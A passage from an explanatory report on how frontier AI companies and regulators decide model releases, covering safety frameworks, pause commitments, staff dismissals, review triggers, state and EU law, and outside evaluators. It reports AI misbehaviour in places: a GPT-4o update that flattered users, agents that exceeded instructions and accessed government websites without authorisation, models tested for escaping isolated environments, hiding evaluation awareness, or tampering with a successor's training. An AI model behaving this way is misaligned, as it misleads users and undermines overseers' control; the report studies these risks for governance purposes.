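The recommendation goes to what OpenAI calls its Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. It can reject the group's advice or decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs, and the members, who serve one-year terms. Members therefore depend for reappointment on the same executive whose launches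 they may recommend delaying.

OpenAI's board is above the chief executive and has a Safety and Security Committee. *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* (Peters, 2024) reported that the committee would have authority to delay launches over safety concerns. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But OpenAI does not need the committee's approval before a launch. The board's power is useful only if someone tells the directors about a problem in time, which may mean within days because launches are a few weeks apart.

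OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a major release, test results and, for models above High, information about the safeguards. It makes no such promise about the advisory group's recommendation. Employees can request a summary of it, with some limits for sensitive information, but outsiders have no regular way to learn whether the chief executive followed the recommendation.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it complies with Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing it that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document covers smaller disasters. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, while the Frontier Governance Framework includes the risk that a model materially contributes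 to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

Under the newer framework, OpenAI deploys a model only if its remaining risk is acceptable, adding safeguards if needed to reduce that risk. Staff must write down why they consider the risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes could undermine that conclusion. When models follow one another quickly, a reviewer can then check whether any of those changes has happened before reusing the old argument.

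The document also names OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible for complying with the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited as responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee these risks for EU purposes. They and the Safety and Security Committee see material changes to the framework, and OpenAI publishes its justification for each change within 30 days of making it. The document refers back to the Preparedness Framework for the release decision, so the chief executive still makes that decision.

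### When a model reached the highest level

Astra was a test of what happens when a framework requires something burdensome. Under the 2025 text, if a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. At the time, OpenAI had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

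By 18 August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The company was still rewriting the framework, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. After the two-week pause in training, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run. Many research jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity remained on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard, but smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls.

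It is hard to say whether this complied with the instruction to halt. If preliminary evidence was not enough to trigger the rule, OpenAI did more than the framework required. Otherwise, the smaller-scale work was permissible only once OpenAI had specified the new standard. The company had to interpret the rule, assess the evidence and write the missing standard while the rule was delaying its most important product. OpenAI stopped a lot of valuable work, but a reader of the 2025 framework could not have predicted which work would stop or for how long.

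OpenAI has since called for more evidence at an earlier stage. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of structured argument from evidence used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration for now and is working on a framework to formalize the practices.

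By November, OpenAI's models and their safeguards had to pass a safety review before each new stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The stages are research, use by employees and release to outside users. During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to escape their isolated environments. Before wider use by employees, staff test the model's behaviour, as they did with Astra, and check that monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before a public release, they run more safety tests and examine the alerts from internal use.

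OpenAI concedes that these demands for stronger evidence slow its releases. Early review helps because a model is easier to stop before the company has announced a date and customers have planned around it. Under the existing framework, however, the same decision-maker still makes the final decision after the additional reviews.

### Anthropic and the commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee the policy and approve important training and release decisions. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, has held the role since 2024. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, staff wrote a report on a model's capabilities, and the chief executive and the officer decided together whether the model was safely below the relevant threshold. Before going ahead with a release, they had to share their decision and the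 feedback on it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The trust can choose a majority of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees do not vote on releases, but they have indirect influence, since directors who owe their seats to the trust may be more willing to challenge the chief executive. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

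Version 2.2 also contained the commitment that made the policy well known. If a model needed stronger safeguards, Anthropic had to put them in place or find temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it could do neither, it had to withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security against theft, delete its weights. It also had to pause the training of comparable or stronger models until its security was good enough. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

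Version 3.0 replaced this in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says the change dialled back Anthropic's earlier agreement to pause development. Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved many of the strictest requirements into the second group. It still expected to delay development if it led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe, which is much narrower than a duty to stop whenever its safeguards fell short.

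The company gave three main reasons. Tests were too ambiguous to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they did not provide the public evidence for caution that Anthropic had hoped for. Governments had shown little interest in turning such commitments into law. And the highest levels of security, meant to stop theft by the most capable states, were probably more than any company could achieve alone. Kaplan told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while others carried on.

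If crossing a threshold automatically stops the company, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the model has not crossed it. A softer rule may therefore produce more honest assessments.

Critics replied that a safety commitment matters mainly when it is hard to keep. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Time that the change suggested methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what models could do. He also worried that, without fixed triggers, danger could build up gradually and no single moment would cause alarm.

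The critics are right that outsiders lost something they could check. A journalist could ask whether the safeguards required by version 2.2 were in place. Under version 3.0, outsiders have to judge whether Anthropic's leaders weighed the risks sensibly, and the leaders can nearly always argue that they did. But the old commitment was weaker than it looked. It had the exception for competitors, and Anthropic's board could change it and did so before the hardest requirements applied.

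Anthropic offers more disclosure in place of the commitment. It publishes the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its safety goals, and a Risk Report every few months that assesses the risks from all its models together. In some circumstances, outside experts review a Risk Report with few or no redactions and publish their opinion. They cannot block a release, though their opinion can embarrass the company. Anthropic has revised the policy repeatedly since February, reaching version 3.4 in July.

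In August, OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI, which had a written instruction to halt, stopped some work, while Anthropic, which had removed its commitment to pause, did not. But the difference in rules may have had little to do with this, because OpenAI had also just had the Hugging Face incident and had a new model that might be Critical.

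### Google DeepMind and companies that disclose less

Google DeepMind relies on committees. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets alert thresholds, which are scores that indicate a model is nearing a dangerous ability. When a model reaches one, staff write a plan and submit it for approval to bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. If the model has reached the dangerous level itself, staff must write a safety case, and Google makes the model generally available only after the appropriate body has judged that case adequate. In September 2025, Google extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

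On paper this is stronger than OpenAI's arrangement, because a committee has to approve the safety case rather than only advise. It is difficult to assess in practice because the framework does not specify how the councils reach a decision, which of them has final authority, or whether a senior executive can overrule them. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, leads the AGI Safety Council, so it is also a body of insiders. DeepMind is a division of a much larger company and has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust.

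Most developers with a published policy promise some internal and external oversight, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists under accountability. The promises vary in detail. Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework describes a review by research and product teams and specialists from other fields, after which a leadership team approves the model, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards. In its 2025 risk management framework, xAI promises to assign "risk owners" to particular dangers but does not say who approves a release.

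DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, included safety tests in its paper on the R1 model, published in *Nature* in September 2025. At that time it had no public framework explaining who could stop a release, so outsiders could not trace how the company made such decisions. Someone may still have reviewed its models, since Chinese law requires providers of public chatbots to carry out a security assessment.

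The table compares the published arrangements. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek describe what those companies had disclosed by the end of 2025.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who else can block | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board | Frameworks, system cards, reasons for major releases |
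| Anthropic | Staff who assess the model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, most of whose members the trust can choose | Policy, system cards, Risk Reports, safety roadmap |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | Internal councils | Not specified | Framework, model cards, some reports on framework tests |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other specialists | A leadership team | Not specified | Framework, some test results |
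| xAI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Framework, model cards |
| DeepSeek | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Technical papers, some with safety tests |

### How staff can object

Employees often learn of a problem before decision-makers do. At OpenAI, anyone can use the company's Raising Concerns Policy to report a suspected breach of the Preparedness Framework or a concern about how the company is applying it. OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports and to act on those it can substantiate. Staff can also ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, so an engineer who doubts a decision can check it against the evidence.

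Since November, OpenAI's staff have also had a way to propose that the company publicly disclose a safety incident. The Safety Advisory Group handles disagreements about disclosure. Its members understand the incident, but the chief executive appointed them, and the incident may reflect badly on a release they recommended.

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and promised to protect them from retaliation. Staff could take complaints about the officer's own conduct to the board. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

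California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, adds some legal protection for employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The act does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected reports, so an employee who takes a concern to one may have to rely on the company's permission.

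Objections can also delay a release without a formal complaint. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of concerns its researchers had voiced. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

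### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, eleven days after that announcement, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

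The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Parts of both accounts could be true. A company that gives outside evaluators access to unreleased models needs rules about what staff may tell them, since a careless message could expose security weaknesses or another company's secrets. But researchers who work with evaluators have to discuss problems with them, including ones the company would rather describe in its own words. To judge the case fairly, an outsider would need to know what the three told METR, what permission they had, and how OpenAI has treated similar breaches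 by people outside the safety teams.

OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in response to safety objections and said so publicly, which is evidence against the idea that it punishes such objections in general. But those objections went to colleagues and managers, while the dismissals concern information that went outside the company, where employees are likely to turn when they can't persuade the people inside. Even if OpenAI was right on the facts, other researchers may now hesitate to write to an evaluator without first asking a lawyer. An evaluator who receives only approved information is less likely to find what the company has missed.

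### Revenue and the final decision

The main criticism of all these arrangements is that the people who decide on a release are also responsible for the company's income. Commercial pressure was unusually strong in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was trying to relax some of the safeguards from the first release of Mythos and Fable, and described the company's tone as business-friendly. Axios also reported that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk less about the dangers of AI, though another investor found his warnings credible.

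*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. If the report is right, the company broke up the team during the same summer in which Astra approached the Critical threshold. A reorganisation would not necessarily weaken the assessments, because the same experts can do the same work in other teams. But it may make the assessments easier to overrule, because a team with its own head can object as a group.

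A conflict of interest can affect release decisions even when everyone is honest about the risk. Suppose that delaying a model for two weeks would cost its developer $200 million in sales, and that releasing it now adds a 1% chance of a cyberattack that does $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so society as a whole would gain from the delay. But if lawsuits and lost customers would cost the developer only a fifth of the damage, its own expected loss is $100 million, and it saves money by releasing the model now.

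One argument for leaving the decision with the developer is that its staff have watched the model during training, know which tests are unreliable, and can read internal alerts that outsiders rarely see. They can also respond within hours. A regulator or a board that had to approve every launch would depend on the developer's explanations, and might approve everything to keep up. Another argument is that when the chief executive signs, it is clear who accepted the risk. If an outside body approved each release, the company could blame that body when something went wrong.

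There is also evidence that companies sometimes decide against their immediate interests. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra on the evening before its annual developer conference, a bad time to admit that a model was not ready. However, publicly known delays and cancellations are a biased sample, because if a chief executive overruled an advisory group that had recommended a delay, the public would see only an ordinary launch. OpenAI may also have had an incentive to be cautious that month, since it had recently disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. Another incident with a more persistent model could have harmed the company more than a late release.

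The argument from knowledge is strongest for the early steps, since outsiders could not write the Capabilities Report or the Safeguards Report nearly as well as the people who built the model. It is a weaker reason for letting the chief executive choose the advisers, overrule them and keep their advice private, because none of those powers requires technical knowledge. The argument from responsibility works only if the company bears the cost of a mistake. In the calculation above, the developer would choose the delay once it expected to pay more than two-fifths of the damage, but after a disaster costing hundreds of billions of dollars, it might be unable to pay that share.

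OpenAI could reduce the conflict without giving up the decision. Its board could appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group, and the company could tell the public whenever its leadership rejected the group's advice. Neither change would delay a launch that its leadership and the group agreed on. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy already included part of this, requiring the chief executive and the officer to inform the board and the trust before going ahead. The officer's independence is less certain, because the officer is a co-founder and co-founders normally own a large stake in the company.

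## Which releases get a full review

A full review can take weeks of expert time, and companies do not give one to every version of every model. If a new version is similar enough to one they have already assessed, they may rely on the earlier assessment. This is often sensible, since a version that only writes shorter answers does not need another round of biology exercises with human participants. But a company has to judge how much a version has changed before running the tests that would measure the change. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides the doubtful cases.

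### From computing power to judgement

The first safety frameworks set numerical thresholds for when to run new tests. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for them whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods, so three times the computing power with methods three times as efficient counts as a ninefold increase. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed for new tests at every sixfold increase or after three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic required them after a fourfold increase or three months of such progress. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the three months to six because it had found that teams were spending time on frequent testing that they could have spent improving the tests.

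All three companies have since dropped the fixed multiples. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said that advances in reasoning were producing new abilities with less extra training. A rule based on training compute could miss those gains. But staff could check whether a model had passed a fixed multiple, while the current rules depend on words such as "significant" and "material", which each company interprets for itself.

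OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address. That includes every frontier model it plans to release and any significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as a major new feature or the release of its weights. Incremental updates and distilled models, which are usually smaller models trained on a larger one's answers, count if they bring "unexpectedly significant" gains. OpenAI ordinarily adds no safety measures to a model it distils or fine-tunes from one below the High threshold, unless it has reason to believe the new model is much more capable.

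OpenAI's framework guarantees the releases it covers only the automated evaluations, which OpenAI designed for frequent releases. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether a release also gets the slower expert studies. OpenAI has promised to rewrite the framework, but it still applied the existing levels to GPT-6 Astra in September and to GPT-6.2 in November.

OpenAI applies one safeguard based on a model's capability, so staff don't have to decide whether the model counts as new. Since the summer, OpenAI has required its expanded monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, regardless of its version number or which models it was built from.

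Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a "critical capability assessment" before the first outside release of a new frontier model. Versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new abilities or materially better performance and Google believes the gain could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

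To decide whether a new version needs a full assessment, Google's staff examine it after post-training, the stage that follows the long initial training run. They consider where the version came from, its size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run quick versions of the dangerous-capability tests, which could catch a narrow improvement, for instance in virology, that general benchmarks miss. The framework also lets Google skip the full assessment for a small release to trusted testers if the responsible internal body accepts the risk. That exception could cover a release like the first 13 days of Gemini 4 Argon.

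Anthropic relies more on a regular schedule. Under version 3.4 of its policy, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish such an analysis. The fuller argument about overall risk may therefore come months after a model's system card.

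| Company | What gets a full assessment | What calls for another | Point of comparison | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Every frontier model planned for outside release | Unexpectedly large gains, major features, release of weights | Existing Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | None in the Preparedness Framework |
| Google DeepMind | A new frontier model before its first general release | A material gain that could undermine the case for release | The last checkpoint with a full assessment | None for individual models |
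| Anthropic | All public models together, in a Risk Report | A significantly more capable model | All models with a published risk analysis | Three to six months |

### How small updates add up

Whether a release gets a full review depends as much on which earlier model it is compared with as on how large an increase triggers a review. Suppose a company fully reviews a model and then releases four updates, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the version before it. No update would meet OpenAI's old twofold threshold or Anthropic's old fourfold one if each were compared only with the previous version. Compared with the last fully reviewed model, however, the second update has 2.25 times the effective compute, which would pass OpenAI's threshold, and the fourth has about 5.1 times, which would also pass Anthropic's.

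Test scores can hide the same drift when each update is compared only with the previous one. Suppose a model solves half of 400 independent tasks, and each update scores three percentage points higher on 400 new tasks. Two such scores must differ by about seven points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the gain from any single update could easily be chance. After five updates, the model solves 65% of the tasks, and the 15-point gain over the original is clear.

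Google's rule handles this reasonably well on paper, because it keeps the last fully assessed checkpoint as the baseline. Anthropic's calendar protects in a different way, because a Risk Report will cover even a series of unremarkable updates within months. But a dangerous version could be on sale for much of that time.

Neither approach fully covers combinations of different kinds of changes. One update might let an agent browse the web, the next let it work for longer, and a third cut its price by 80%. Each update could pass its own check, even though together they give an attacker a cheap, persistent agent with internet access. None of the three frameworks lists a lower price as a reason for reassessment. OpenAI's rule on changed conditions could cover the combination, but only if someone considered the three updates together.

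METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) proposes more frequent, lighter checks. A developer following it might run quick tests at every doubling of effective compute, after each post-training phase, and before giving the model new tools or opening it to new teams. A full assessment would follow any material change in the model's abilities, its tendencies or the way people can use it. Changes in tendencies matter because a model can become more harmful without becoming more capable.

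### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned this from an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update reached all users on 25 April 2025, ten days after the company published its revised framework. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. A week later, OpenAI published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

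The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of feedback and memory. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so the ratings probably made the problem worse.

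Before launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their responses with everyone else's, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, however, said that the model felt slightly off. They were mainly worried about its tone and style, and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy internally for some time, but none of the tests it used in launch decisions measured it.

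OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable test results and a vague objection from experienced people. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was particularly weak evidence in this case because people tend to rate a model higher when it flatters them, and flattery was the fault the test needed to detect.

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI's staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, they changed its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The change quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

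OpenAI then changed its review, promising to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test results were good. It planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users volunteer to try updates early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to explain even small updates in future, including their known limitations.

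A stricter capability trigger would not have caught this update, because the model had not become better at hacking or biology. OpenAI did review it, but the review included no measure of the behaviour that changed. For small updates, running a short set of behaviour tests on every version is probably more useful than lowering the threshold for a full review.

### What the law requires before release

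California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

Every frontier developer must include basic facts in this report, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and describe the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

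SB 53 does not require a state official to approve the model, and it does not define "substantially modified". A developer can therefore decide that a point release falls outside the rule, and the state's attorney general would have to challenge that decision afterwards. The act does require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which is small compared with the income from a major model.

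New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The legislature's original bill would have banned developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban and brought the act close to California's, and both now require developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

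The European Union asks for more before a release. Its AI Act has imposed duties on the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show they comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act, mainly by delaying separate rules for high-risk systems.

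A company that has signed the code must assess a model's systemic risks, decide that they are acceptable and send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. In some cases the company can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 working days later. The office does not have to approve the report before the launch, but it receives far more information than the public does.

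Under the Commission's guidelines, versions developed from the same large training run generally count as one model. A point release may therefore need only an updated report. According to OpenAI, a company would update its report if, for example, further training materially changed the model's abilities, a new integration increased the risk, or a serious incident occurred.

OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It lists three exceptions: the model's abilities have not materially changed since the last update, a more capable model is due in less than a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". The second exception made sense when new models were rare, but a company that releases one every few weeks could use the exception repeatedly. The older model might then stay available with an old report, though the new model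 would still need its own.

The code allows a lighter review for models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, one the company has already assessed. METR's draft, which draws mainly on the code, applies this comparison to one risk at a time. The new model must create no materially different risk scenarios and must score no more than negligibly higher than the earlier one on relevant quick benchmarks. There must also be no other known change that could materially increase the risk. A company that meets these conditions can use lighter tests, monitor that risk less after release and go without an outside evaluation.

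The reference model must have had a full assessment, unless it was on the market before the code's publication on 10 July 2025. This prevents a company from comparing each update only with the one before it. If the reference model later proves unsafe, METR's draft gives the company six months to find another or fully assess the models that relied on it. Six months is a long time, because a company may release several models in one autumn.

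The lighter route probably suits cheaper versions of existing models best. A new flagship would rarely qualify, because companies release flagships to score higher than their predecessors.

### Disputes over missing and late reports

Before these laws took effect, a company could publish a model card late without breaking any statute. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 with no card. According to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), Google said the release was experimental and the card would follow when the model became generally available. Google also said it had already done safety tests and adversarial red teaming.

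Google published a short card about three weeks after the launch. Outside experts told TechCrunch that the card contained little detail and did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. Google published a fuller report later. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the international safety commitments it had made in Seoul in 2024. Google replied that it was meeting those commitments and that outside testers, including UK AISI, had examined its models. The commitments were voluntary, so no regulator could rule on the complaint.

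Calling a release "experimental" would matter less in California today. SB 53 excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. That exclusion fits a small group of testers, but it would be hard to apply to a release to the general public.

OpenAI gave a different reason for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a separate card. When the model reached ChatGPT in May, Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, added that it introduced no new ways of interacting with users and was less intelligent than o3, which OpenAI had already released. Around the same time, OpenAI published some of the model's safety scores on a new web page.

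That is a fair argument about dangerous abilities, because an attacker could already use the stronger o3, but it is weaker for behaviour. The security company SplxAI ran about 1,000 simulated cases and found that GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o. Its tests were no substitute for a full review, but they examined differences in behaviour that a comparison with o3's intelligence leaves out. No official ruling followed here either, since system cards were voluntary. OpenAI's argument would not be enough under SB 53, which defines a frontier model by its training compute, regardless of whether the company sells a better one.

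In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation under SB 53. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated the model as High in cybersecurity, but the group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by failing to apply safeguards that its own framework required.

The disagreement is over how to read a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. One column lists the safeguards required for a model rated High in cybersecurity, including protections against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. The next column, which describes the risk, mentions models that combine cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI took this to mean that the protections were required only for models with both abilities. It told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex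 had completed the full testing and governance process, and that the company had found no long-range autonomy, based on proxy tests and its experts' judgement. It said it was confident it had complied with SB 53, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The Midas Project reads the text more accurately, since the column of required safeguards contains no such condition. OpenAI's reading fits the apparent purpose of the rule, because a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to defeat the company's controls. But OpenAI wrote the rule and could have clarified it before the launch. California's attorney general, who enforces the act, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Fortune asked.

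A similar complaint might be harder to bring now that OpenAI relies on its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53. OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards in this newer framework, which has no equivalent of the disputed table entry. If OpenAI broke a stricter promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that it had still followed the framework that SB 53 covers.

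## Review by outside evaluators and governments

Complaints like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex are hard to settle because the developer holds most of the evidence. Outside evaluators and government testers can examine some of it, often before a launch. They mostly work on terms the developer has agreed to, and none of the private evaluators working with OpenAI and Anthropic can stop a release. The US government can apply much more pressure. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models to comply with a federal directive, and two weeks later OpenAI limited a launch to customers whom officials had approved.

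### What testers receive and what they may publish

By default, OpenAI gives outside testers a model in the form it intends to release. If a test needs more, the company may also provide early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards, the model's written reasoning and some of the company's own test results. It can also agree not to retain a tester's prompts, which helps keep confidential test questions out of future training data.

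Checkpoints let testers see how a model's behaviour changed during training. *Scheming research*, by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, lists an assessment that compared GPT-5.6 Sol with its pre-release checkpoints and with other recent OpenAI models. A model's written reasoning helps testers notice when the model suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) calls suspicion stated in the reasoning "verbalized" evaluation awareness, and expects more capable models to be better at concealing their suspicions. Testers who find no such remarks therefore can't conclude that the model was unsuspecting.

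The contracts OpenAI was using in late 2025 gave it a lot of control over what testers could say. In the excerpts it published, testers could use their work for non-commercial research but needed written approval to publish it. Anything an unreleased model produced was confidential. In one excerpt, the contract's terms were also confidential, so a tester could not freely explain its restrictions. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular have published work after this review.

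The rule on unreleased models matters most when a company cancels a model because of what a tester found. Under terms like these, the finding then stays confidential unless the company agrees to release it.

OpenAI offers to pay its testers, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results. It uses those results as evidence when it makes its own decision about a release. A tester can change a release only by persuading the company, and must find the problem while there is still time to fix it. SecureBio, for example, found in time that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra would help with some DNA orders.

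Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final checkpoint comes too late, because some of the worst risks arise during internal deployment, when a misaligned model might tamper with the training of its successor. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testing the model itself would not reveal a gap in them. Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face incident, which arose well before there was a final checkpoint for outsiders to test.

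### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access close to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluation in September 2026 and compared it to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

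Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic gave them company equipment and a workspace. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto publication, as Boero (2026) also stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic, with less access and narrower rights to publish.

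This was a real change for METR. Five days after the announcement, it published a review done under the old terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers had to trust that a harsher review would also have been published.

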